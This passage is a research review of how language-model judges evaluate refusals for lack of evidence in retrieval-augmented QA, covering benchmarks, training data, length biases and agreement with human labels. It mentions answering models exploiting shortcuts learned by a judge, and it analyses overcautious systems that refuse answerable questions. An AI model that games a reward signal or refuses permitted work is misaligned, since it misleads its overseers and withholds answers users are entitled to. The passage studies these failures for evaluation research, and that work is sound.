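Members of the real panels also agreed little more than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, barely exceeded 0.2 even on the best split. Disagreement can help a panel if most members are right on most pairs, but no member of the 70B panel chose the valid refusal in both orders on more than 42% of unanswerable questions. The researchers also counted order-dependent verdicts as ties, which limits how much voting can help.

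### Reasoning models

Training a model to reason had a larger effect than most changes to the prompt. R1-Distill, the reasoning-trained version of Llama-3.3-70B, had a discrimination score about 25 points higher than the original model's with either prompt.

Part of that lead may come from steadier verdicts rather than better reading of the context. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using RewardBench, a general test of judges. When the responses swapped places, the 4B model's consistency was 83.4% without reasoning and 91.3% with it. For R1-Distill, separate accuracies for each order would show how much of the gain comes from steadier verdicts.

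RewardBench gives its judges only an instruction and two responses, so it can't test whether reasoning helps them judge refusals for lack of evidence. In its safety category, which involves refusals, a detailed rubric raised the 4B model's score from 84.2% to 95.3%, while reasoning raised it to 87.7%. The rubric covered both correct refusals and needless refusals of safe requests, so it is a useful template for a prompt that covers both correct and needless refusals for lack of evidence. But the size of the gain may differ there, because whether a request is dangerous doesn't depend on a set of passages.

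A judge's score on general tests is a poor guide to its particular skills. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 with the team's own small judge, FARE-8B. GPT-5 won by 29 points on JudgeBench, which covers difficult knowledge and reasoning, but lost by almost 5 on When2Call, a test of judging tool use. The pairwise comparison doesn't include ContextualJudgeBench, although the team includes two of that benchmark's researchers. The 2026 scores that Franzone and colleagues published for Qwen3.5-9B don't fill this gap, because their setup didn't let the model reason about its verdict.

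### Right verdicts for the right reasons

A judge can pick the right response for a bad reason, and you can't tell this from its accuracy. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o check the explanations that six judges gave for their correct verdicts. Counting only the verdicts whose explanations passed lowered consistent accuracy by about 20 points on average. Explanations mostly passed for verdicts on refusals, but not for verdicts on completeness and conciseness.

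This check is easier to pass on refusal pairs for several reasons. The difference between refusing and answering is so visible that almost any explanation will mention it. Refusal validity is also the first criterion, whereas on a completeness pair the judge must first find both responses equally faithful, and it fails the check if it bases its choice on a supposed difference in faithfulness. Finally, the definition that GPT-4o received for refusals is broad. It combines refusal validity with faithfulness and covers both correct refusals and correct answers, so a judge could pass by calling the chosen response more faithful.

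Passing the check is therefore weak evidence that a judge understands refusals. A judge that always preferred the answer and always explained that the other response refused needlessly would pass on every correct verdict. All its correct verdicts would be on answerable questions, where that explanation is true, and GPT-4o would never check its wrong verdicts on unanswerable questions.

Those wrong verdicts may be more informative because the explanations can show where the judge erred. If the explanation describes the context as containing the answer, the judge misread the context, and adding a step to check whether the context is sufficient should help. If the explanation acknowledges that the answer is missing but the judge still prefers the substantive response, the error is in the ranking, and a clearer rule about refusals should help.

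*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses a stricter approach to reasons.

This 2026 study gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores each finding by the reason the judge gives, because a judge can easily flag a problem for the wrong reason. The same method would also work for edited contexts such as those in FaithEval, where researchers know which fact they removed. A judge would get credit for preferring the refusal only if it named the missing fact in its explanation.

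*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a judge whose training rewarded its reasoning but not its final choice. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. A test of refusals should therefore score the explanation and the verdict together, on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

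## Experiments that change the judge's training data

Developers build most specialist judges by training general-purpose language models on pairs of responses with a known winner. Comparing a judge with the model it was trained from shows how that training affected its treatment of refusals.

### Training on general preferences

Xu and colleagues made this comparison on ContextualJudgeBench for both sizes of SFRJudge and for Atla-Selene-8B. The table adds the other judges in their study that started from the same two Llama models. It gives consistent accuracy in percent, and the discrimination scores here and below are calculated from the published accuracies.

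| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Discrimination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B (base)** | 28.0 | 43.2 | −28.8 |
| SFRJudge-8B | 70.8 | 22.0 | −7.2 |
| Atla-Selene-8B | 74.4 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-8B | 60.8 | 12.0 | −27.2 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B (base)** | 59.6 | 48.0 | 7.6 |
| SFRJudge-70B | 87.6 | 32.4 | 20.0 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | −6.4 |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 50.0 | 42.0 | −8.0 |

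Five of the six trained judges became much better at rejecting needless refusals but much worse at accepting valid ones, while the sixth, Self-taught-evaluator, got worse at both.

Xu and colleagues say training damaged the judges' ability to identify valid refusals, but the base model for the 8B judges, Llama-3.1-8B, may never have had that ability. A judge that ignored the context would match its results exactly if it preferred the refusal in both orders on 43% of pairs, preferred the answer in both orders on 28%, and changed its verdict with the order on the rest. Training seems to have replaced the 8B model's weak preference for refusals with a strong preference for answers. SFRJudge-70B is better evidence that training helps, since it gained 28 points on answerable questions and lost about 16 on unanswerable ones, though verdicts that changed less with the order could account for some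 of the net gain.

They attribute this to a hidden assumption in judge training data that every response tries to do what the user asked. If valid refusals rarely appear in the data, a judge can learn that attempting an answer is always better.

If the hypothesis is right, the judges' training sets contain very few pairs in which a refusal for lack of evidence wins. Counting these pairs would check that, but it couldn't show that their scarcity caused the errors. Testing the cause would require training the same base model twice on the same general data, once with a few hundred added pairs in which a valid refusal wins and once with the same number of other pairs. The hypothesis predicts that only the first judge will improve on unanswerable questions, and that it won't get worse on answerable ones.

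### RAGferee: training pairs that include valid refusals

Coman and colleagues came close to running that experiment with RAGferee, a method for turning a question-answering dataset into training pairs. They used MS MARCO, which has about 800,000 queries, each with ten short web passages. They discarded the 38% of queries marked as having no answer because they considered them too easy.

The researchers made harder unanswerable questions from the remaining ones. MS MARCO also marks which passages contribute to the answer, and the researchers searched a separate collection of about 10 million documents for the full web page each passage came from. If the page for any contributing passage was missing, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The pages that remain are often relevant, so a judge can't succeed just by noticing that the context is off topic.

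The rule probably creates some wrong labels, because it marks a question with two useful passages as "unanswerable" when only one is missing, even if the other is enough to answer it.

DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, sorted the questions by topic, complexity, popularity and how quickly the answer goes out of date. Coman and colleagues drew a varied sample of 50,000, including 5,000 unanswerable questions, and had 15 open models respond. DeepSeek-V3 then labelled each response for whether it declined properly, addressed the question and stuck to facts in the context. The researchers didn't compare these labels with human judgments.

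On an unanswerable question, the winning response is a refusal and the losing one attempts an answer. On an answerable question, the winner addresses the question with supported facts, and the loser either fails to address it or gets the facts wrong. A needless refusal can therefore be a loser, because it fails to address the question. The researchers balanced the sample so that each of the 15 models supplied about 6% to 9% of the winners and about 6% to 9% of the losers, which makes it hard for a judge to succeed by recognising one model's style.

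This produced 5,000 pairs, and 4,000 of them were used for training. About 400 of the training pairs consist of a valid refusal and an unwarranted answer.

### What the training loss teaches

The main RAGferee judges are reward models, trained with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the judge gives the winner a score of s₊ and the loser a score of s₋, the loss for that pair is

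−log σ(s₊ − s₋), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the winner's score is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower. Training adjusts the judge to reduce the average loss. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so the judge learns whatever feature best separates winners from losers.

A simplified case shows why the context has to be one of those features. Suppose a judge can tell only whether a response refuses or answers. It can then learn a single number, the gap g between the score of a refusal and the score of an answer. If refusals win a share w of the training pairs that set a refusal against an answer, the average loss is smallest when σ(g) = w, which gives

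g = log(w ÷ (1 − w))

When refusals win 10% of the training pairs (w), the score gap g is −2.2, and at 40% it is −0.4. The refusal gets the lower score in both cases, so this judge rejects every refusal, valid or not. Adding valid refusals to the training data narrows the gap but changes none of the judge's choices until refusals win more than half of the pairs, at which point the judge accepts every refusal. Xu and colleagues suspect that refusals are missing from the training data. That would explain a strong preference for answers, but adding refusals helps only if the judge can also learn when a refusal is the better response.

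### Results with and without the context

Coman and colleagues tested this by training a second set of judges that were never given the passages. The table gives accuracy on ContextualJudgeBench's answerable and unanswerable questions. Guessing would give 50% on each.

| Base model | Trained with passages | Score | Trained without passages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.8 / 66.4 | 59.2 | 82.8 / 25.2 | 8.0 |
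| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92.8 / 71.2 | 64.0 | 92.8 / 7.2 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 92.0 / 82.8 | 74.8 | 84.0 / 21.6 | 5.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92.4 / 81.6 | 74.0 | 76.0 / 11.2 | −12.8 |

The 14B judge scored 92.8% on answerable questions whether or not its training data included passages, but including them raised its score on unanswerable questions by 64 points. Across all eight splits of the benchmark, the 12B judge scored 74.5% when trained with passages and 54.8% when trained without them.

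The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the researchers also dropped the label for factual support when choosing pairs for the second set. On answerable questions, the losing responses in that set were therefore ones that failed to address the question. More of them may have been needless refusals, which could push a judge further towards answers. But this can't explain the difference in discrimination scores, because a fixed preference for either answers or refusals leaves that score at zero.

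Two of the printed examples show the difference. In one, a user asks how to be a zero-bug programmer, and the only passage recommends not coding at all. The 24B judge trained with passages preferred the response that repeats this advice. The version trained without them and Skywork's 27B reward model both preferred a refusal that cites a lack of "detailed methodologies". In the other example, a user asks what mTOR stands for. The judge trained with passages accepted the valid refusal, while the other two preferred the answer supplied from memory.

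Coman and colleagues trained the same four base models to write a verdict, the letter of the better response, and measured their consistent accuracy. This gives a fairer comparison with SFRJudge and the other judges in the first table.

| Base model | Before training | Score | After training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.0 / 33.2 | −36.8 | 75.2 / 61.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 54.0 / 63.2 | 17.2 | 83.6 / 68.0 | 51.6 |
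| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 24.8 / 12.0 | −63.2 | 77.6 / 70.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 50.8 / 54.8 | 5.6 | 80.8 / 64.4 | 45.2 |

All four judges improved on both kinds of question, whereas training on general preference data had improved results on one kind and worsened them on the other. The 14B judge scored 51.6, at least level with o1's 44.4, although it is far smaller and writes no reasoning. These results are the strongest support so far for the idea that missing training examples are the main problem. They don't isolate the effect of the refusals, because RAGferee also changes the questions, the passages and the kinds of losing response. Training without the 400 valid refusals would show how much of the gain depends on them.

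The reward models needed very little training data. With 500 pairs, they beat most of the ordinary reward models on the whole benchmark, and with 1,000 they beat all the earlier judges. Their average accuracy peaked at 4,000 pairs. By comparison, Skywork's reward models were trained on 80,000 general pairs and InternLM2's on 2.4 million.

### LegalRewardBench and the length of refusals

Franzone and colleagues put far more weight on refusals in LegalRewardBench. Each of its 100 questions has six contexts, three with the key passage and three without it. Four models responded to each question with each context, which produced 2,400 responses and 3,600 possible pairs. Of those pairs, 1,220 had a clear winner.

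| What separates the two responses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Needless refusal against an attempted answer | 610 |
| Valid refusal against an unwarranted answer | 347 |
| Faithfulness, correctness or completeness of two answers | 263 |

How the researchers built the context determines which response wins a refusal pair, so a labelling model only had to identify which response refused. Four models did this with 99.9% raw agreement. The researchers kept all the pairs for a question together in either the training or the test data, so a judge wasn't tested on questions it had trained on.

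The rule still produces debatable cases. In one pair, the question is whether the court must excuse a juror who knows the accused, and the passage says that the court *may* excuse someone who can't be impartial. The winning response is "No", on the grounds that the passage doesn't mention a requirement. The losing response is that the context is insufficient, which a cautious lawyer might prefer.

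Most of the unanswerable pairs have contexts that look relevant. When the replacement passages were random, the four models refused 95% of the time, which left at most 20 attempted answers. Each attempt can pair with no more than three refusals, so random passages account for at most 60 of the 347 pairs. When the passages came from the two search methods, the models attempted an answer about a quarter of the time.

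The refusals in these pairs are only about a ninth as long as the answers. This is a problem because Franzone and colleagues' models score a response by summing the log probabilities of its tokens, so length has a large effect on the score.

Suppose a model gives every token a probability of 0.6, whose natural logarithm is −0.51. The totals are then

- refusal of 12 tokens: 12 × −0.51 = −6.1
- answer of 104 tokens: 104 × −0.51 = −53.1

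The refusal scores much higher than the answer, although both texts are equally predictable to the model. To match the refusal's score, the answer's tokens would need an average log-probability of −6.1 ÷ 104, or about −0.059, which is a probability of about 94% per token. A judge that scores this way will accept nearly every short refusal, so it will appear to do very well on unanswerable questions and very badly on answerable ones.

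Length appears to influence Ministral-8B's judgments on ContextualJudgeBench, but it can't be the only influence. Before training, the model was right on 82% of the conciseness pairs for question answering, where the better response averages 116 tokens and the worse one 281. On the completeness pairs, the better response is also shorter on average (98 tokens against 113), but Ministral-8B chose it only 28% of the time.

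When Franzone and colleagues test on LegalRewardBench, they divide the total log-probability by the number of tokens, which removes the length penalty. Length still affects training, because they trained their judges with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which compares how far training has raised or lowered the total log-probability of the winner and of the loser. A change of 0.05 per token moves the total of a 104-token answer by 5.2 and that of a 12-token refusal by only 0.6. The model can therefore reduce its loss most easily by making long answers more or less probable in general. In the legal training set, the long answer wins 451 of these pairs and the short refusal wins 264, so such changes would largely cancel out without teaching the model much about the evidence.

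### Rewriting the pairs to equal lengths

Franzone and colleagues had Ministral-8B rewrite the short responses to make all the responses similar in length. The table shows how Ministral-8B performed as a judge after training on different data. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training data | Accuracy on LegalRewardBench |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3 |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9 |
| ContextualJudgeBench pairs | 67.6 |
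| Original legal pairs and ContextualJudgeBench | 66.0 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs and ContextualJudgeBench | 84.9 |

Gemma2-2B improved almost as much, from 61.8% to 81.4%. Franzone and colleagues conclude that the structure of the pairs matters more than their number, which fits the arithmetic above. But the rewriting changed much more than length.

On unanswerable questions, the rewriting model expanded the valid refusal to two or three sentences that explain what is missing. On answerable questions, it was told to ignore the context and not to refuse, and it replaced the needless refusal with a confident answer from general legal knowledge. Those pairs no longer contain a refusal, so they test whether a judge prefers an answer based on the passages to an invented one.

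The accuracies in the table come from 280 pairs rewritten in the same way. Before rewriting, 83 pairs set a valid refusal against an unwarranted answer, and 159 set an answer against a needless refusal. After rewriting, a judge could get all 83 right by always preferring the refusal, because a refusal never loses in this set. It could get many of the 159 right by preferring answers that mention "the provided context", because the invented answers were written under instructions not to cite it. If the second rule worked on all 159, a judge that used both rules and guessed on the other 38 pairs would score about 93% without reading the passages.

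So 84.9% is no evidence that the judge can tell valid refusals from invalid ones. The large advantage of the length-balanced data is also hard to interpret, because only the judges trained on that data had trained on the kind of text used in the test. A fair comparison would score both groups on the original test pairs, using the average log-probability.

### Newer open models before and after training

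ContextualJudgeBench is a better test because it still includes needless refusals. Franzone and colleagues split it into 1,600 pairs for training and 400 for testing, then added the 940 length-balanced legal pairs to the training set. The table gives accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions for some of their models, including two sizes of Qwen3.5 from 2026. These figures use the total log-probability, which is less of a problem here because the refusals and answers have similar lengths.

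| Model | Before training | Score | After training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 74.4 / 30.0 | 4 | 93.0 / 78.0 | 71 |
| Gemma2-2B | 93.0 / 32.0 | 25 | 93.0 / 68.0 | 61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.8 / 20.0 | 2 | 93.2 / 60.0 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | – | – | 93.2 / 58.0 | 51 |
| Phi4-mini | 81.8 / 30.0 | 12 | 90.9 / 54.0 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 90.5 / 32.0 | 22 | 92.9 / 42.0 | 35 |

The test set has so few refusal pairs that each score has a margin of error of roughly 14 to 18 points. Most of the gains are too large to be chance, but the ranking of the trained models is uncertain. The 27B model did no better than the 9B one. Qwen3.5-2B, which the researchers didn't train, scored 86.4% and 30.0%, so the newest base models start with the same preference for answers as the older ones.

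The training method matters as well as the data. When Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B on only the winning responses from the same pairs, its accuracy on the whole ContextualJudgeBench test set rose from 56.8% to 60.3%. With DPO, which also uses the losing responses, it reached 72.7%. Training a model to imitate good responses makes them more probable but doesn't make tempting bad responses less probable.

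### Reading the context or learning a style

The trained models in the last table were trained on 1,600 pairs from the same benchmark, which weakens their results. They couldn't have memorised the test, because no refusal question shares its context with another, but they could have learned how the splits differ in layout. A judge that learned to prefer answers after numbered passages and refusals after continuous text would improve on both splits without checking for the evidence.

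RAGferee's judges never trained on ContextualJudgeBench, so their scores on it are more convincing. RAGferee also tests judges on its own set of 500 pairs. Judges trained with passages scored between 77.4% and 83.4%, and those trained without them scored between 51.4% and 55.2%. The responses therefore contained very little that models trained without passages could use to pick the winner. But only about a tenth of these pairs involve valid refusals, so a clue found only in those pairs would barely affect the overall score.

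A judge could still learn a shortcut from the length of the context. The contexts for RAGferee's unanswerable questions each lack at least one page, so they are probably shorter on average than those for answerable questions, as they are in ContextualJudgeBench. A judge that learned to favour refusals when the context is shorter would do well on both. Training without passages would remove this shortcut, but it would also remove the evidence.

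The results on RAG-RewardBench, which has long contexts, could come from a judge that looks for evidence or one that goes by context length. On pairs with unanswerable questions, the 12B RAGferee judge chose the right response 71.0% of the time, less often than the best ordinary reward models. When Coman and colleagues removed the passages, its accuracy rose to 78.3%, as it should for either kind of judge.

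The clearest sign that a judge is reading the text comes from a test without refusals. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "yes" to almost every question about US housing law. After training on ContextualJudgeBench and the legal pairs, it correctly answered 60.7% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and 74.2% of those whose answer was "no". Its discrimination score rose from 0.3 to 34.9. A preference for one style of response can't explain this gain, because the responses are opposite conclusions. The two Qwen3.5 models gained less than three points in overall accuracy on the same questions, so the training doesn't always produce this kind of improvement.

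Matched contexts would settle the question for refusals if researchers replaced the sentence containing the answer with one of equal length, so that neither length nor layout could be a clue. No published test of these judges appears to do this.

### Using a trained judge to train an answering model

Neither team used its judges to train a model that answers questions. Coman and colleagues leave that open, and Franzone and colleagues measured only choices between finished responses. The nearest experiments use other rewards. *GRACE* (2026) trains an answering model on both answerable and unanswerable questions and rewards grounded answers and informed refusals, but it requires knowing the key evidence for each question in advance. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) uses a learned critic. Its reward is the task score minus a penalty based on the critic's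 estimate of the risk of invented content. A refusal makes few claims that could be invented, so whether such a system learns to refuse too often would depend on how the task score treats refusals. An experiment with a RAGferee judge would have to track needless refusals and unwarranted answers separately during training, because the answering model will tend to exploit any shortcut the judge has learned.

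## How well judges agree with people about refusals

ContextualJudgeBench and similar benchmarks score judges against labels that researchers fixed when they built the tests. Other studies have people label responses from real systems, then count how often the judge gives the same label. These studies often merge the question of whether a response is a refusal with the question of whether the refusal was warranted. A judge can usually identify a refusal without reading the passages, but it usually needs them to decide whether the refusal was warranted.

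### Recognising a refusal

*AbstentionBench* includes one of the more careful checks of whether judges recognise refusals. Three of its researchers labelled 300 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as full refusals, partial refusals or answers, and discussed each disagreement. They refined their judge's prompt on half of the responses and tested three judges on the other half.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
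|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 96% | 77% |

Precision is the share of responses the judge labeled as refusals that people also labeled as refusals. Recall is the share of responses people labeled as refusals that the judge also caught. The three judges are almost equally accurate, but the two larger ones miss more refusals and mislabel fewer answers as refusals than the smallest one does.

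From these figures, we can calculate that about 60 of the 150 test responses were refusals, of which Llama 3.1 8B missed about 10 and Llama 3.3 70B about 15. This difference is too small to show which model is better at finding refusals. The researchers chose the 8B model because it had the highest recall and cost the least to run.

Low recall distorts the refusal rate that a judge reports, which counts both the refusals it finds and the answers it mistakes for refusals. The share of answers mistaken for refusals works out at about 9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3% for Llama 3.3 70B.

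| True refusal rate | Llama 3.1 8B reports | Llama 3.3 70B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 18% |
| 60% | 53% | 46% |
| 90% | 76% | 68% |

A judge that misses refusals makes a system that properly refuses unanswerable questions look worse than it is, because each missed refusal counts as an unwarranted answer. It also makes an overcautious system look better by hiding its needless refusals of answerable questions.

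The distortion is large enough to affect published results. In *AbstentionBench*, GPT-4o's average reported refusal rate on questions it should refuse is 69%. If the judge's error rates were the same throughout the benchmark, the true rate would be about 81%. For a version of Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, the reported 46% would become 50%, so the gap between the models would grow from 23 points to 31. But the researchers checked no responses from reasoning models, whose low refusal rates are the benchmark's best-known finding. Those models may word their refusals differently, so the judge could miss more or fewer of them.

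*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) later found slightly lower agreement with a similar prompt. It tested models that can search for information before responding. One annotator labelled 100 of GPT-4o-mini's responses to unanswerable questions, and the judge, also GPT-4o-mini, gave the same label to 84 of them. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response a refusal and the annotator did not.

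The judge therefore counted four more refusals than the annotator. This raises the models' scores, because every extra refusal counts as a correct response, though Xie and colleagues call it a conservative bias. The difference may be due to chance. If the judge were equally likely to err in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 6 would occur about 45% of the time.

The paper also compares GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of two Llama 4 models. Pairs of judges agreed on an average of 92.3% of refusal labels, more often than the default judge agreed with the annotator. The judges all used the same prompt and may have misread the same responses, so their agreement with each other can't replace a human check.

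Judges can recognize refusals nearly perfectly when the responses are simple. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked models about invented people, companies and stars, such as the chief executive of "Dalete Systems", and required them to respond with a single short phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the responses into refusals and made-up answers. A manual check of 200 found no errors, which puts its true error rate below about 2%.

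Short phrases are rarely borderline, and the most common borderline case is covered by the judge's instructions, which say to count any specific guess as an answer. In a harder task, the judge also had to decide whether answers about real people and things matched a reference. It agreed with people on 83.3% of 120 responses. That sample deliberately included ambiguous and time-sensitive facts, so many of the disagreements may be about whether an answer was correct, not whether the response was a refusal.

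### Hedges, partial answers and corrections

Some responses refuse without using any of the usual phrases. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user asks for two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, and GPT-4o-mini replies that cotton rats mostly eat plants and that dragons are mythical. A judge that looks for "I don't know" would miss this refusal, because the model corrects the question instead of declining to answer.

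A hedged guess is harder to label, because researchers disagree on whether it counts as a refusal. Lu and colleagues count "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as an answer, but the looser prompt in *AbstentionBench* would let a judge call it a refusal.

Xie and colleagues use different rules for answerable and unanswerable questions. On answerable questions, a hedged response counts as correct if it includes the right answer and no errors. On unanswerable ones, "I am not sure" is an example of abstention. A model that began every response with "I'm not sure, but" could therefore get credit for answering the answerable questions and for refusing the unanswerable ones. But the abstention prompt also has a rule that caveats alone don't make an attempted answer a refusal, so two careful readers could apply the prompt differently.

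Other responses answer only part of the question. In an example from *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Peng, Choubey and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for the full name and address of Granny, a character in *The Beverly Hillbillies*. The response gives her name as Daisy Moses and says her address isn't available. Peng and colleagues label this response "unanswered". Under Lu and colleagues' rule for real entities, a response that gives any specific value counts as an answer.

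Neither label describes the response well. If the documents contain the name but not the address, the response combines a warranted answer with a valid refusal, and a judge can grade it properly only by grading each part separately. Requiring a single label for such responses will cause disagreements even between people who understand them perfectly.

When three researchers on Peng and colleagues' team sorted 150 responses into answers, refusals and requests for clarification, their agreement rate was only 0.76. An automated judge can't be expected to agree with such labels much more closely than the researchers agreed with each other.

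### Acceptable responses to unanswerable requests

The same team also tested whether judges can tell a good response to an unanswerable request from a bad one. Their framework, UAEval4RAG, generates requests that a RAG system shouldn't simply answer, using the system's own documents. The requests fall into six categories:

- underspecified requests;
- requests with a false premise;
- nonsensical requests;
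- requests for something the system can't produce, such as a photo;
- unsafe requests;
- relevant questions that the documents don't answer, called "out-of-database".

Only the last category directly tests refusals for lack of evidence. To build it, the framework collects recent news articles on the same subjects as the documents, and a language model writes a question and answer from each article. The framework then retrieves the six most relevant passages from the original documents and keeps the question only if a model can't produce the answer from them.

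A response is acceptable if it deals with the problem in the request, and the criteria vary by category. For an out-of-database question, the response must refuse or point out that the documents lack enough information. For a request with a false premise, correcting the premise is enough. The published examples show that refusing and responding acceptably aren't the same thing.

| Request | Response | Type | Acceptable? |
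|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pet allowed? | Says it depends on the location and gives one example | Answered | Yes |
| When is the resort open? | Asks which resort the user means | Clarification | Yes |
| Play a recording of the storming of the Bastille | Says it couldn't find one and offers to look for another | Unanswered | No |
| In which year of the 20th century was the Battle of Agincourt? | Says the battle was in 1415 | Unanswered | Yes |

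The response about the Bastille gives the wrong reason for refusing. The system handles only text, so it should have said that it can't play audio. Instead, the response suggests that another recording might work.

Three models from 2024 and early 2025 judged whether the 150 responses were acceptable. GPT-4o matched the researchers' labels on 84.0%, DeepSeek-R1 on 83.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 81.3%. The researchers' own agreement rate on these labels was 0.83, so the judges agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. With 150 responses, the margin of error is about six points, so the differences between the judges are too small to rank them.

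Some of the disagreement may come from conflicting instructions. The published criteria accept an explicit refusal of an underspecified request. But the judge's prompt gives "I don't know" as an example of an unacceptable response to "Who was the Prime Minister in 1956?", because the system should have asked which country the user meant. A person who followed the criteria would therefore mark the judge's verdict wrong even though the judge had followed its prompt.

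A bigger limitation is that the judge's prompt identifies the problem with the request. For an underspecified request, the prompt starts by stating that the request is underspecified, and it includes the request and the response but not the retrieved passages. The 84% therefore measures how well GPT-4o identifies a suitable reaction to a known problem. It can't measure whether GPT-4o can detect a needless refusal, because every request in the test has something wrong with it.

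Teams that rely on the acceptable rate alone will tend to choose systems that refuse too much. In one setup, Peng and colleagues instructed a GPT-4o system to answer only from the retrieved passages and otherwise refuse. Its acceptable rate rose from 55.6% to 87.8%, but its correct answers to ordinary questions from MuSiQue fell from 52.2% to 18.0%. They also calculated a joint score, weighting correct answers at 0.7 and acceptable responses at 0.3, though they let users choose their own weights. The system's joint score fell from 53.2 to 38.9.

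Other researchers have applied the same measures to newer systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (*Investigating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, 2025). The original human check used responses from a GPT-4 system, so its 84% figure may not hold for models that write longer or subtler refusals.

*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search Wikipedia and reuse lessons from earlier tasks. A newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, decides whether the agents' responses to unanswerable questions are acceptable, meaning that they refuse or seek clarification. Tan and colleagues report high agreement between the judge and people on randomly chosen cases.

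This judge grades only the unanswerable questions. For answerable ones, a program checks whether the response exactly matches the reference answer, so a needless refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. When the researchers added written advice about unanswerable questions to a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent, its acceptable rate on one dataset rose from 19.5% to 60.7%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 51.0% to 44.7%. They suggest that such losses reflect excessive caution. Grading the answerable questions with a judge that recognises refusals would show how many of the lost correct answers had become refusals.

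### Explanations that follow a refusal

A refusal can be correct while its explanation is wrong. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, give the example of a maths problem that defines x but not y and asks for x² + y. One model might invent a value for y. Another might refuse but ask for something irrelevant, and a third might refuse and explain that y is undefined. A judge that checks only whether a model refused would give the last two the same grade.

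Liang and colleagues instead have a judge compare the model's explanation with a reference explanation of why the question is unanswerable. During training, a model earns 0.3 points for refusing an unanswerable question and another 0.7 if a small, strict judge decides that its explanation matches the reference. For the final evaluation, the researchers use o4-mini, whose verdicts they consider closer to human preferences.

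This test is stricter than asking whether a response is acceptable, but easier than judging validity. The reference explanation already identifies what is missing, so the judge only has to decide whether two explanations mean the same thing. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference explanations, so a judge that matches them perfectly will also repeat any mistakes in them.

The method also cannot assess refusals of answerable questions, because those questions have no reference explanation. During training, a fixed rule deducts one point for such a refusal. Judges have to check a refusal's explanation against the passages only when a test includes invalid refusals, as ContextualJudgeBench does.

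### High agreement when refusals are rare

In ordinary use, most responses may be answers. A judge can then agree with people nearly all the time while being useless on refusals.

Suppose people and a judge each mark the same 1,000 responses from a company's document assistant as good or bad. The assistant answers 960 questions and refuses 40, and people consider 30 of the refusals valid. The judge agrees with people on 95% of the answers, but it marks every refusal as bad.

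| Responses | Number | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 960 | 912 |
| Valid refusals | 30 | 0 |
| Invalid refusals | 10 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 922 |

The judge's overall agreement with people is 92.2%, well above the 84% for UAEval4RAG's best judge. But it rejects every refusal, so its accuracy is 0% on valid refusals and 100% on invalid ones. Those add up to no more than a context-blind judge's accuracies would. A judge that graded answers equally well and got every refusal right would reach 95.2%, so getting every valid refusal wrong lowers overall agreement by only three points.

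The problem is worse with a smaller check, because a random sample of 200 responses would include only about eight refusals. If the judge agreed with people on four of them, its true agreement on refusals could be anywhere from about 22% to 78%.

The obvious remedy is to sample valid and invalid refusals separately and report agreement on each. With 50 of each kind, the margin of error is at most about 14 points. In this example, finding 50 invalid refusals would require screening about 5,000 responses. A judge that recognises refusals could do the screening, but human reviewers would never see the refusals it missed. These would mostly be implicit and partial refusals, which are the hardest for judges to recognise, so the team should also have people read a sample of the responses that the judge classified as answers.

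### When the judge already knows the question is unanswerable

*AbstentionBench* includes both answerable and unanswerable questions, but its prompt gives the judge the correct label for each one. The prompt includes a warning that the label can be noisy and shouldn't be the main basis for the verdict. Even so, when a hedged response is hard to classify, a label indicating that the model should have refused could easily push the verdict towards "refusal". Reversing the label on a sample of borderline responses and counting how many verdicts change would measure this effect.

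Xie and colleagues checked their judge's refusal labels against a person's only on unanswerable questions, and Lu and colleagues used invented entities, so refusal was always the right response in both studies. Because every refusal in these checks was valid, a judge could agree with people on every response without being able to tell a valid refusal from an invalid one.

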